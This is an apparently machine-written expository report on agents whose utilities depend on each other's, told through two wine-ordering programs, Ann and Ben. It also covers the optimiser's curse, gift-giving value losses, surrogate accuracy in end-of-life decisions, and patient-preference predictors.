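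Ann still has to meet the other requirements after reading the table, although some of them become easier. If Ben's table gives 10 to "the wine goes to me", Ann has to change the entry to "the wine goes to Ben". Two programs may share a list of outcomes and the concepts that describe them if they have the same design, but may not if their designs differ. Ann can add the table's numbers to hers without choosing a scale, but the scale of those numbers is arbitrary. If Ben's programmer had made every number ten times larger, Ben would order the same wines, but Ann would give him ten times the weight.

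Not every program has a table to copy. If Ben's preferences are spread over millions of numbers that no one has learnt to interpret, Ann could copy the whole program and still not know which part to put in place of V.

A copied table goes out of date as soon as someone edits the original. Ann could avoid this by storing the address of Ben's table instead of its contents, and looking up the current numbers each time she places an order. This is a pointer in the programmer's sense, and it works as long as the table contains only numbers. If an entry in Ben's table depends on Ann's utility, the program has to go back to Ann's table to compute it, and the pointer there leads to Ben's table again.

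## When two agents each care about the other

The two wine-ordering programs loop because each one's goal refers to the other's. People can do the same when one asks "What do you want to do?" and the other answers "Whatever you want to do." GuySrinivasan gives this exchange in *Taking into account another’s preferences* as the obvious way for mutual concern to go wrong. Usually, though, a little algebra resolves the circularity.

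Write u for Ann's own tastes, the part of her preferences that doesn't depend on what anyone else prefers, and v for Ben's. Ann gives Ben's function the weight a, and Ben gives hers the weight b:

U = u + aV

V = v + bU

V is Ben's whole function, which includes his concern for Ann, and U is Ann's whole function, which includes her concern for Ben.

### Solving the loop

Replacing V in Ann's equation with Ben's equation gives

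U = u + a(v + bU) = u + av + abU.

Moving abU to the left and dividing by 1 − ab gives

U = (u + av) / (1 − ab),

and in the same way V = (v + bu) / (1 − ab).

A program could also follow the pointers round and add up what it finds. Each full trip from Ann to Ben and back adds another copy of u + av, multiplied by a further ab:

U = (u + av) · (1 + ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + …).

One commenter on the post compares these terms to reflections in a pair of mirrors. If a and b are positive and ab is below 1, the reflections get fainter, and the series in the second bracket adds up to 1/(1 − ab).

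Suppose Ann and Ben will share a bottle, and this time Ann has her own tastes. Let a be 0.5 and b be 0.4, so ab is 0.2 and 1/(1 − ab) is 1.25.

| | Zinfandel | Sauvignon |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's own tastes, u | 2 | 8 |
| Ben's own tastes, v | 10 | 0 |
| u + 0.5v | 7 | 8 |
| Ann's whole function, U | 8.75 | 10 |
| v + 0.4u | 10.8 | 3.2 |
| Ben's whole function, V | 13.5 | 4 |

For the Zinfandel, the running total of the series is 7, then 8.4, 8.68 and 8.736, so a program that stopped after four rounds would be very close to 8.75.

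Despite the endless reflections, Ann still prefers the Sauvignon and Ben the Zinfandel. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, study a model in which each person's value is a weighted average of her own tastes and the other's whole function. They prove that as long as both people give their own tastes some weight, their whole functions are equal only if their own tastes are.

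### Own tastes or the whole function

The factor 1.25 multiplies Ann's number for every bottle and every gamble. A positive multiplier changes no preferences, so she can drop the factor and use u + av, the goal she would have had if she had cared only about Ben's own tastes from the start. So for two people with ab below 1, caring about the other's whole function leads to the same choices as caring only about the other's own tastes, with the same weight a.

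GuySrinivasan derived this result and found it hard to believe because b has disappeared, so how much Ben cares about Ann seems to make no difference to what she should choose. He suspected that a already included some of b. A simpler explanation is that Ben's concern magnifies everything in Ann's goal equally. Whichever of them enjoys the wine, Ann is pleased, which pleases Ben, which pleases her again. A larger b strengthens this effect in the same proportion in both cases, so the balance between her tastes and his doesn't change.

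Another commenter objects that the factor does matter, because happiness is better when people share it. Ann may enjoy a meal more with Ben than alone, and the formula seems to capture this, since 1/(1 − ab) is 1.25 when they are together and 1 when a and b are zero. The reply in the thread is that this compares two different pairs of weights, whereas the proof holds for one pair at a time. Broome's warning about causes of preference also applies, because the formula doesn't show which pair of weights Ann would prefer. If she prefers eating with Ben, it is safer to count his company as part of the outcome, and so include it in u.

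Decision analysts, who help people make their preferences explicit, disagree about which version to use. According to Simon and colleagues, David Bell and Ralph Keeney argued in 2009 that a model of altruism should include only each person's own tastes. In their example, a woman at dinner with her partner enjoys her meal, which makes him happier, which makes her happier, and so on without end. Bell and Keeney objected that this process never ends and that it double-counts value. Simon and colleagues prefer the whole function because it represents what the other person wants more accurately, and because they think people may find it more natural to weigh someone's overall well-being than their enjoyment of one thing. They answer the objection by solving the equations directly, much as a game theorist finds an equilibrium without tracing each successive response.

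This takes care of the endless process. The worry about double counting needs the further point that the common factor cancels. In Ann's final goal, a unit of her own taste counts as 1 and a unit of Ben's as 0.5, exactly as in the version with own tastes only. She would count herself twice if she stopped halfway round the loop. If she included Ben's concern for her tastes but not what follows from it, her goal would be

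u + av + abu = (1 + ab)u + av,

and her own tastes would count as 1.2 against 0.5 for his.

With three people, the two versions can differ even if everyone calculates correctly and there is no loop of concern. Suppose Ann gives Ben a weight of 0.5, Ben gives his friend Carol a weight of 0.4, and there is no other concern between them. Let u, v and w stand for Ann's, Ben's and Carol's own tastes. If Ann cares only about Ben's own tastes, her goal is u + 0.5v, which gives Carol no weight. If she cares about his whole function, her goal is u + 0.5v + 0.2w, which includes Carol, whom Ann may never have met, because Carol matters to Ben.

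### Caring too much

If a and b are both 1, then ab = 1 and the equations are U = u + V and V = v + U. Suppose Ann and Ben are lovers who care only about each other. They have no tastes of their own, so u and v are zero and both equations become U = V. Any utilities satisfy this, provided that Ann and Ben have the same ones. They could both rank the Zinfandel first or both rank it last, and their goals don't determine which. Their preferences are therefore indeterminate, which is different from being indifferent between the bottles.

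Adding some tastes can leave the equations with no solution. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, repeat an example from the economist David Pearce in which each person's utility is 1 plus the other's. Ann's utility can't be 1 more than Ben's while his is 1 more than hers. They also show that the equations can have two solutions when the functions aren't straight lines. If each person's utility is the square root of the other's, both can be at 0 or both at 1. Two people who love each other might both be miserable or both be happy, and either state would sustain itself.

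Above 1, the equations have a solution again, but a strange one. With a = b = 2, it is

U = −(u + 2v) / 3.

The equations seem to describe two people who like wine and are very fond of each other, but according to the solution each is worse off whenever either gets more of what he or she likes. Pearce considered this absurd because no plausible process leads to it. If u falls by 1, Ann's utility should fall by 1 at first, so Ben's falls by 2, hers falls by a further 4, and the decline never stops. Similarly, the terms of the series in ab are now 1, 4, 16 and so on, so its sum grows without limit, while the algebra gives a finite negative number.

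For the shared bottle, these are the results when a and b are both 2:

| | Zinfandel | Sauvignon |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, caring about Ben's own tastes | 22 | 8 |
| Ben, caring about Ann's own tastes | 14 | 16 |
| Ann, solving for whole functions | −7.3 | −2.7 |
| Ben, solving for whole functions | −4.7 | −5.3 |

If Ann and Ben each care about the other's own tastes, Ann wants the Zinfandel for Ben's sake and Ben wants the Sauvignon for hers. They disagree, but their goals are not paradoxical. If they each care about the other's whole utility function and trust the algebra, each wants their own favourite, which is surprising for two people so devoted to each other.

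Commenters on the forum post disagree about whether ab above 1 would stop anyone from deciding. GuySrinivasan suspects that two people who both care too much never reach a decision. One commenter replies with a couple whose weights are 0.01 and 1,000, so that ab is 10. One option gives him 1 and her 0, and the other gives him 0 and her 1. Their totals grow without limit, but both are higher for his option after the first round and every later one. The reply is correct, and it holds more generally. After any number of complete rounds, Ann's total is a positive multiple of u + av, so her ranking never changes even if the total has no limit. But a couple who reason this way have in effect dropped the equations for U and V and gone back to own tastes.

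The product ab matters here, not either weight alone. Ann can give Ben a weight of 50 without trouble if he gives her a weight of 0.01. Doubling all of Ben's numbers halves a and doubles b, so the product stays the same. Simon and colleagues think a product above 1 is unlikely in practice, since analysts usually ask people for weights that add up to 1. Under that convention, neither a nor b can exceed 1, and ab equals 1 only if neither person gives any weight to his or her own tastes.

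### Love and hate in economics

Economists ask the same questions about larger groups. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies when people whose utilities depend on one another's have unique utility functions over what each of them consumes. The answer relies on matrices with a dominant diagonal. For Ann and Ben, the matrix has the rows (1, −a) and (−b, 1), so its diagonal is the two 1s. The diagonal is dominant if units can be chosen so that the 1 in each row is larger than the weight beside it. With positive weights, this is possible exactly when ab is below 1. Bergstrom also extends the theory to an endless sequence of people, which is useful for studying generations who care about one another.

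Ten years earlier, Bergstrom had posed the problem as a puzzle in *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue*. Romeo and Juliet love spaghetti and each other, and they wear flimsy clothing over their "abdominal hedonimeters", presumably so that each can see how happy the other is. *Mutually altruistic trends in resources allocation* credits Bergstrom with discovering a transition point in the utility functions of people who care about each other. The paper extends the result to any two consumers who are not indifferent to each other, including hostile ones.

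Ray and Vohra's main theorem covers players who hate each other as well as players who love each other. It applies to games in which a player's payoff depends only on her own action and the other players' payoffs. The system of payoffs must be coherent, which means that it has exactly one solution for every combination of actions and that payoffs cannot spiral upwards or downwards without limit. The same must be true of any subgroup when everyone else's payoffs are fixed, and payoffs must vary continuously with one another. Ray and Vohra prove that every equilibrium of such a game is Pareto optimal. In other words, if no player can do better by changing only her own action, no other combination of actions would make someone better off and nobody worse off.

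Suppose Ann and Ben each order their own dinner, and u and v depend only on each person's own dish. With ab below 1, Ann's goal is proportional to u + av. She can affect only u, so she orders her favourite dish, and Ben does the same. If they are fond of each other, this equilibrium is the best result for both. If they dislike each other, with weights of −0.5 each, Ann would be happier if Ben's dinner were worse. But spoiling only his would hurt him, and spoiling both would leave at least one of them worse off on balance. So no change from the equilibrium can help one of them without hurting the other.

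The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of an equilibrium that is bad for everyone. Each of two players can cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each. Ray and Vohra note that one can describe this as a game between people who care about each other's payoffs. Let a player's own taste be 6 if she cooperates and 3 if she defects, and let each give the other's payoff a weight of −2. Solving the two equations gives the right payoffs in all four cases. But the product of the weights, ab, is 4. A player who defects lowers her own taste from 6 to 3 and still raises her payoff, because the sign reverses, as it did for the lovers with weights of 2. Ray and Vohra prove that every way of writing the prisoner's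 dilemma in this form violates either coherence or continuity.

Ray and Vohra don't claim that games of love and hate are common. The wine shop isn't one, because when Ann buys a bottle for Ben, her action affects him directly through his own tastes, not just through her payoff.

### When Ben has the wrong idea of Ann

So far, each person's goal has contained the other's actual utility function, whether or not anyone could calculate it. One commenter on the forum post says that "even worse stuff can happen" when two people are mistaken about each other, but doesn't say what. The following derivation, which is original to this report, shows one thing that can go wrong.

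Suppose Ben has adopted a fixed estimate of Ann's tastes, û, and it is wrong. His function is now V = v + bû. Ann has a pointer to his whole function, and she knows him well enough to get it right. Her goal is then

U = u + aV = u + av + abû.

The loop is gone, because Ben's function doesn't refer back to Ann's. But Ann's goal now includes a mistaken estimate of her own tastes, with weight ab.

In the shared-bottle example, suppose Ben has Ann's tastes reversed. He has adopted 8 for the Zinfandel and 2 for the Sauvignon, but her real numbers are 2 and 8. As before, a is 0.5 and b is 0.4.

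| | Zinfandel | Sauvignon |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's own tastes only: u + 0.5v | 7 | 8 |
| Ben's whole function, with a correct estimate: u + 0.5v + 0.2u | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Ben's whole function, with the wrong estimate: u + 0.5v + 0.2û | 8.6 | 8.4 |

Ann buys the Sauvignon if she aims at Ben's own tastes, but the Zinfandel if she aims at his whole function, because he wants it both for himself and for her. She knows he is wrong to think she likes it, but telling him doesn't help because his estimate of her tastes is fixed.

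The result would be different if Ben had a pointer and were merely mistaken. His goal would then be v + bU, so Ann's would reduce to u + av as before, and she would buy the Sauvignon. His mistake could still lead him to choose the wrong bottle for her, but it would not affect her goal.

In *On pure altruism*, Dziewulski and Woźny (2026) describe a person who affects someone else by a function that takes the other's preferences and returns the person's own. If she always adopts the other's preferences, the function returns its input unchanged. If her preferences stay the same whoever she is dealing with, the function is constant, which they call egocentric or paternalistic. Ben's function is constant because his estimate is fixed. He may have good intentions, but his preferences are v + bû whatever Ann's tastes are. Dziewulski and Woźny assume that the person knows the other's preferences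 exactly, and they leave cases in which each affects the other for later work.

A pointer to Ben's own tastes protects Ann from his errors about her, but it also means she ignores his real preference that she drink Zinfandel. This seems acceptable when the preference is about her own tastes, which she knows better than he does. It is harder to accept when Ben's concern is for Carol, since Ann would then ignore something that matters to him and that he may understand better than she does. How much this matters depends on ab. In this example, Ben's estimate has to favour the Zinfandel by more than 5 points before it changes Ann's choice.

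### Counting some people twice

The common factor cancels as long as Ann is choosing by her own goal. It no longer settles the matter if someone adds up everyone's goals to decide for the group. The sum for Ann and Ben is

U + V = ((1 + b)u + (1 + a)v) / (1 − ab),

which is proportional to 1.4u + 1.5v when a is 0.5 and b is 0.4. Ben's tastes count for more than Ann's because she cares more about him than he does about her.

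The philosopher Ronald Dworkin worried that utilitarian arguments in politics can give some people's preferences extra weight. Suppose people who never swim want the town to build a swimming pool because they admire swimmers. If the town counts this preference, each swimmer benefits from his own preference and from somebody else's as well. Dworkin called this double counting and thought it corrupted a method that is supposed to treat people as equals.

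An essay in the online discussion of comparing utilities, mentioned earlier, gives an example with five siblings. Each gives every other sibling's whole function a weight of 0.1, except the eldest, Primus, who gives the others 0.2. Solving the five equations shows that Primus's generosity lowers the weight of his own tastes relative to his siblings'. In the function of the second sibling, Secundus, Primus's tastes have a weight of 5.5 for every 6 given to each of the other three. If the siblings add up their functions to make a joint decision, Primus's tastes count 55 for every 60 given to anyone else's. This happens because helping a younger sibling also pleases Primus, at the higher rate of 0.2, and Secundus cares about Primus, so he has a further reason to help the younger one. Helping Primus pleases the others only at 0.1, so Secundus has less additional reason to help him.

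The essay suggests that siblings should care only about one another's own tastes. Secundus would then give Primus the same weight as he gives the others. But this doesn't fully solve the problem if the siblings still add up their goals. Primus's tastes would count as 1 in his own goal and 0.1 in each of the other four, for a total of 1.4. A younger sibling's would count as 1 in his own goal, 0.2 in Primus's and 0.1 in each of the other three, for a total of 1.5. Everyone has an equal say only if the joint decision counts each person's own tastes once and leaves out their concern for others.

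One reader of the essay sees no injustice. If a group wants to satisfy its members' preferences, it should worry less about Primus, because helping the others already gives him much of what he wants. Caring about someone's preferences includes caring about the people he cares about, so a count that leaves out his preferences about others doesn't fully respect him. The essayist agrees with this last point but worries about incentives. Suppose Ann takes on Ben's function in full before they agree to pool their goals, while he stays selfish. Her goal is u + v and his is v, so the average is proportional to u + 2v. She would have done better to stay selfish until they had a deal.

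The reader agrees that this incentive is bad but thinks it is a problem for bargaining strategy and shouldn't affect the account of what people value. If Ann adopted Ben's values as a bargaining move, it makes sense to reward her for it. But if she simply cares about him, a decision that favours his tastes gives her part of what she wanted.

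## Acting on a fixed estimate, and what its errors cost

When Ben had fixed a wrong estimate of Ann's tastes, correcting him could not help. Ann causes the same problem for Ben if she fixes an estimate of his tastes. If her goal is to maximize the average function, she buys the rosé even if he calls the shop to ask for Zinfandel.

### What Ann does with the news

The rosé still ranks highest by Ann's goal, so she isn't reasoning badly. Suppose a hypnotist offers to replace her estimate with Ben's actual function for free. After the treatment she would buy the Zinfandel, which her present goal scores 1.5 below the rosé, so she declines. She would even give up as much as 1.5 to avoid the treatment. She would have welcomed it a day earlier, before she made the estimate part of her goal.

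Ann still responds to news about the wines. If the shop assistant tells her that the bottles labelled rosé contain Sauvignon, she puts hers back and looks for real rosé. How much she can still correct depends on what she gave numbers to. If she had given 10 to "Ben enjoys his drink" and 0 to "Ben leaves his glass untouched", instead of giving numbers to wines, his call would be evidence about which bottle leads to which outcome, and she would buy the Zinfandel without any change in her goal. A fixed estimate of what Ben ultimately wants is safer in this respect than a fixed estimate of the means to it, but it can still be wrong. Ben might want a bottle from his cousin's vineyard out of loyalty and not enjoy it.

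### The most that a wrong estimate can cost

There is a simple limit on the damage. Write V(x) for the utility that Ben's actual function gives to an option x, and V̂(x) for Ann's estimate of it. Suppose the estimate is never off by more than e, for any option on offer. Let b be the option that is really best for Ben and c the one Ann chooses. Then Ben's loss is

V(b) − V(c) = [V(b) − V̂(b)] + [V̂(b) − V̂(c)] + [V̂(c) − V(c)].

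The V̂ terms cancel, so this is true whatever the estimate is. The opening bracket is the amount by which Ann underrates the best option, which is at most e. The middle one can't be positive, because she chose c for having the highest estimate. The last is the amount by which she overrates her choice, again at most e. So

V(b) − V(c) ≤ 2e.

Ben loses the full 2e only if Ann underrates the best option by e, overrates another by e, and these errors are just enough to make her choose the wrong one. If he values one bottle at 10 and another at 6, and she estimates both at 8, then e is 2 and he loses 4 if she picks the wrong bottle.

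The loss is usually smaller than the limit. When Ann buys the rosé for a Zinfandel drinker, her largest error is 5.5, so the limit is 11. The three brackets are 5.5, −1.5 and 0, and Ben loses 4. If she had adopted the Sauvignon drinker's function, the limit would be 20 and the loss 10. The limit also holds when the options are gambles, because an average of errors of at most e is at most e.

The argument protects Ben much less when Ann has preferences of her own. Suppose she can spend Saturday helping him move house, which is worth 20 to him and 0 to her, or go to a concert, which is worth 0 to him and 19 to her. With a weight of 1 on Ben's function, helping wins by 20 to 19. But suppose her estimates are each off by 1, so that she thinks helping is worth 19 to him and the concert 1. Then the concert wins by 20 to 19, and Ben loses 20, ten times the supposed limit of 2. The argument limits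 the loss in the combined goal, U + aV, to at most 2ae. By that standard Ann has lost only 1, because the 19 she gains from the concert offsets all but 1 of Ben's loss.

The limit also applies to one choice at a time. If Ann buys Ben a bottle every month, the rosé leaves him 4 worse off each month and 48 worse off over a year. If she made a new guess each month, some of her errors would probably cancel out, but a fixed estimate is wrong in the same direction every time.

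### Errors that do no harm

Ann's errors matter only if they change what she chooses. If she has no relevant tastes of her own, she can overrate every bottle by 5, or double all of Ben's numbers, and still buy the right one. She can also rank the other bottles in the wrong order, as long as the best one stays first. If the best option's true value is more than 2e above every other option's, errors of size e or less cannot put another option ahead of it.

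When the errors are random, the chance of a harmless one grows with the gap between the options. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, simulated a choice among three options whose true values are equally spaced. The chooser estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error that has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and takes the option with the highest estimate. Some of the published figures were wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them. These are some of the corrected results:

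| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of choosing the best | Average overestimate of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

Ann should worry most about options that differ by roughly as much as her typical error, because Ben's average loss is highest there. With no gap between the options, he loses nothing whichever she picks. With a gap of 3, he loses 3 or 6 if she chooses wrongly, but she does so only about 2% of the time, so his average loss is around 0.1. With a gap of 1, she chooses wrongly 27% of the time, and he loses at least 0.27 on average.

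### Why a wider choice makes matters worse

In the right-hand column of the table, Ann overrates the bottle she chooses, even though her errors average out to zero for each bottle. This is the optimiser's curse. She picks the bottle with the highest estimate, and a bottle is more likely to have the highest estimate if she has overestimated it.

The effect grows with the number of options. In his *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), Ben-Haim derives it from the distribution of the highest estimate. If F(v) is the chance that one estimate is at most v, and the errors are independent, the chance that all n estimates are at most v is F(v)ⁿ. When the options have equal true value and the errors have standard deviation 1, the chosen option is overestimated on average by 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. The same formula gives 2.51 for a hundred.

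An overestimate harms Ben only if it leads Ann to choose something worse for him. If a hundred wines are equally good for Ben, Ann can badly overestimate the one she buys without making him worse off. The harm comes when a well-understood option competes with many poorly understood ones. Suppose Ann knows exactly how much Ben likes rosé, and the shop also has n obscure wines, each worth 1 less to him than the rosé. Her estimate of each obscure wine has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance that all n look worse to her than the rosé is 0.841^n, since 84.1% of normal errors are less than one standard deviation above the mean.

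| Number of obscure wines | Average overestimate of the one that looks best | Chance that Ann passes over the rosé |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.51 | Over 99.9% |

Ben loses 1 whenever Ann passes over the rosé, so his average loss rises from 0.16 to almost 1 as the shop adds wines he doesn't want. This happens even though her estimates of the individual wines are as accurate as before.

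The size of the curse depends partly on how independent the errors are. In Smith and Winkler's example, two options are equally good, and the chooser is equally likely to overrate or underrate each by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one option looks better than it is. If the errors always go the same way, the chance falls to 50%, and on average the chooser doesn't overrate her choice. So if Ann overestimates how much Ben likes wine in general, that mistake affects her estimates for all wines and doesn't add to the curse.

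Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what one expected beforehand. If the errors tend to be as large as the real differences between wines, and both are normally distributed, Ann should move each estimate halfway towards the average wine. When all the estimates are equally unreliable, this lowers her expectations but doesn't change the ranking. It can change her choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post about the paper, illustrates this with boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labelled accurately. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. In the commenter's example, these labels ranged from 36 to 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets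 45 coins, 5 fewer than in the accurately labelled box.

Ben-Haim and other readers of the post object that the remedy needs probabilities for the true values and for the errors, and it isn't clear where people are supposed to get them. The objection is fair, but an agent who is about to fix an estimate has little choice but to allow for her uncertainty first, because she can't make the correction later. In the wine shop, the most likely function gives the Sauvignon 10 when Ann expects only 5.5, while the average function has no such bias.

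### How well people choose presents

All this depends on how large the errors are in practice. Few people, if any, are strictly fixed-estimate agents, but psychologists, doctors and economists have measured how well people estimate one another's preferences, and these are the estimates such an agent would hold fixed.

Gifts let us measure the cost of such errors in money. In *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, Waldfogel (1993) surveyed Yale students about their holiday gifts. In January, 86 students on an economics course estimated what the givers had paid for all their gifts and what they would pay for the same gifts themselves, leaving out any sentimental value. On average, they estimated that the givers had paid $438 and said they would have paid $313. In March, 58 students valued each gift as the amount of cash they would have liked equally well. They put the cost at $509 and the value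 at $462.

Waldfogel averaged the ratio of value to price across recipients and got 66% in the first survey and 87% in the second. People generally demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so he expected the gap and thought the true figure lay between the two. He concluded that holiday giving destroys between a tenth and a third of the value of gifts.

The second survey also shows how the results vary with the giver, once cash and gift certificates are set aside for the ratios:

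| Giver | Number of non-cash gifts | Average value as a share of price | Share of all gifts given as cash or certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 31 | 99% | 6% |
| Partner | 8 | 92% | 0% |
| Parents | 113 | 87% | 10% |
| Sibling | 49 | 86% | 6% |
| Aunt or uncle | 24 | 64% | 14% |
| Grandparent | 15 | 63% | 42% |

The numbers for friends and partners are uncertain, but the contrast with grandparents, aunts and uncles is large, and it fits the idea that people who know someone's tastes less well choose worse. Grandparents also give cash most often, which lets the recipient choose. Waldfogel's model predicts this for givers who realise that their presents are unlikely to suit the recipient. The American Economic Association notes in a summary of the research that Waldfogel later endorsed gift cards as a compromise.

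Other economists disputed the size of the loss, and some doubted that there was one. The Free Market (1997), a newsletter of the free-market Ludwig von Mises Institute, reports a survey by critics in which more than half of 209 students valued a gift above its price. Waldfogel's theory allows for this, because a giver can do better than cash if she knows of something the recipient would like but hasn't come across. For example, Ann might know a grape that Ben has never tried. The surveys are small, the students guessed the prices, and the answers depend on how the question was worded, so the share that givers waste is quite uncertain, though the ranking of givers by how much they waste seems more trustworthy.

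### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

The stakes are higher when a patient can no longer speak for herself. In many places a surrogate, often a relative, then has to choose the treatment that the patient would have chosen. Doctors call this the substituted judgment standard. The surrogate has a pointer to the patient's utility function but cannot ask the patient about it, and so can do no better than act on an estimate.

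David Shalowitz and colleagues combined the results of 16 studies of such estimates. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, researchers gave patients hypothetical scenarios, such as a stroke that leaves them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and asked which treatments they would want. The researchers separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. Together the studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90% of the scenarios were about treatment needed to save or sustain life.

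*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* reports that the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin assigned by law. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a similar median of 71% in studies of dementia and other cognitive impairment, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

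A figure like 68% is hard to interpret without knowing how easy the questions were. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs considered four decisions about treating a stroke, and the surrogates were right 76.5% of the time. That sounds respectable. But 97.5% of the patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug in preference to no treatment, and 97.5% of the surrogates predicted that they would. If the surrogates had handed out their predictions at random, in those proportions, they would have matched the patients in

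0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95.1%

of cases. They actually matched them in 96%. The kappa statistic expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance: (96 − 95.1) / (100 − 95.1), or about 0.18. For the hardest of the four decisions it was −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

The published counts for three of the decisions also allow a comparison with someone who knows nothing about the individual and always predicts what most patients chose:

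| Decision | Surrogates right | Majority choice right |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Procedure to remove the clot, or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard randomised trial, or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

The comparison flatters the majority rule a little, since it uses these same patients to find out what the majority wants. Even so, knowing the patient seems to have added nothing on these questions. (It might add more on questions that divide people evenly or touch on their deepest values.)

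The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates predict better after talking to the patient in advance. Shalowitz and colleagues found no significant gain from earlier discussion, and *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, summarises research in which talking mainly made surrogates less likely to answer that they didn't know. But the dementia review includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs that linked earlier discussion with a 29% increase in accuracy, and a 1997 study of 60 pairs in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient talk about her values.

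A surrogate can also give a wrong answer despite estimating her partner's wishes correctly. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believe they should follow their partner's wishes but can't entirely put their own aside. Some of their apparent errors may come from a different attitude to risk. A surrogate who knows what her husband wants may still not want to be the one who takes a risk with his life.

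### Statistical and language-model predictors

If the majority's choice does as well as a relative, a statistical model should be able to do better than either. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed one in 2014, the Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes surveying many people about their age, religion, education, experiences and values, and about the treatments they would want in various scenarios. When a patient lost the ability to decide, the model would estimate what people like her tend to prefer. This resembles Ann's average function, with survey data in place of her 45% and 55%.

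A newer proposal, the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, would train a language model on the patient's own writing, such as her emails and posts. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) supports the proposal on the grounds that surrogates are often inaccurate and find the task very stressful. The paper adds that many of these cases have no medically best option, so the decision has to depend on the patient's values.

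In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that such a system faces a dilemma. If the patient's writings contain real evidence about what she would want, her family and doctors can read it themselves, and they know more of the context. If the writings contain no such evidence, the model will still produce a plausible answer, but at best it will be based on what similar people want. This is a good reason to demand that a predictor show its evidence. It is less convincing as a general objection, because the evidence may often consist of small hints spread over thousands of messages that no relative has time to read.

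People have proposed using these systems before establishing how well they predict. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, from June 2026, suggests that AI may turn out more reliable than surrogates overall, but acknowledges that research has not yet shown how the two compare. So there is no established accuracy figure for language models to compare with the surrogates' 68%. The paper also describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. That is hard to reconcile with 68% if chance means 50% accuracy on a yes-or-no question, though it is close to what the kappa values in the stroke study suggest.

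The same paper cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. An estimate fixed early can therefore become wrong, even if it was accurate at the time.

### Reading one's own values into others

Besides making random errors, people may also err towards their own preferences when they estimate someone else's. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, tested this in a laboratory in Cologne. They gave 303 participants the role of "Choice Architects", who decided which options would be available to other participants, the "Choosers". Each option combined a payment on the day with a payment six months later, and more money now meant less in total. One menu, for example, offered nothing now and €15 later, €2 now and €12 later, or €4 now and €2 later. The Architects could remove options, or leave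 them in and send advice. Their own pay did not depend on what they removed.

They removed the least patient option 33% of the time and the most patient one 5% of the time. When they removed something, 65% said the Chooser was better off with the smaller menu and 26% said he was worse off.

The Architects had earlier made similar choices for themselves. Among those who restricted others, the most patient capped the Chooser's immediate payment about €1 lower than the least patient did. The researchers call this ideals-projective paternalism. An Architect might do this because she wrongly estimates that the Chooser shares her values, or because she knows he doesn't and thinks hers are the right ones. In the second case, she isn't trying to estimate his preferences.

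The experiment partly separates the two, because the Architects also predicted what Choosers would pick from the full menu. They could earn up to €10 for accuracy. The least patient Architects expected Choosers to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient ones expected, although both groups were predicting the same people. So at least some of the projection is a mistake about others. This mistake made the restrictions harsher than the Architects intended. Patient and impatient Architects expected to override about the same share of Choosers, but the patient ones overrode more. Of the most patient quarter, 29.5% underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect, compared with 9% of the least patient quarter.

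Disapproval also mattered. In another version of the task, both payments came on the same day, one in euros and one in an experimental currency whose exchange rate only the Chooser knew. Architects had no grounds to disapprove of a Chooser's exchange rate, and the share of rounds in which they removed an option and called this helpful fell from 26% to under 12%.

The Architects responded to information about the Chooser, though not always as much as he might have liked, so they were not fixed-estimate agents. When they learned that a Chooser was impatient and regretted it, they imposed more patience on him than on one who was impatient and happy about it. A strict fixed-estimate agent who had projected her own values onto a Chooser would have ignored his account of himself.

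This kind of bias is worse for Ann than random error. If she likes dry wine and assumes that Ben does too, she will overrate every dry wine in the shop, and buying another dry bottle will not reveal the mistake. Projection may also be hard for her to notice, because an estimate of Ben's tastes that matches her own is likely to feel obviously right.

### Reasons to fix an estimate anyway

With errors this large, it might seem that nobody should ever fix an estimate. There are three things to be said for it.

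An agent that acts on a fixed estimate is predictable. If Ben knows which function Ann has adopted, he knows what she will bring to every dinner. He can plan around her mistakes by buying the Zinfandel himself and letting her bring the rosé. If she kept revising her estimate of his preferences based on whatever she had last heard, he would have to guess what she had heard to predict what she would bring.

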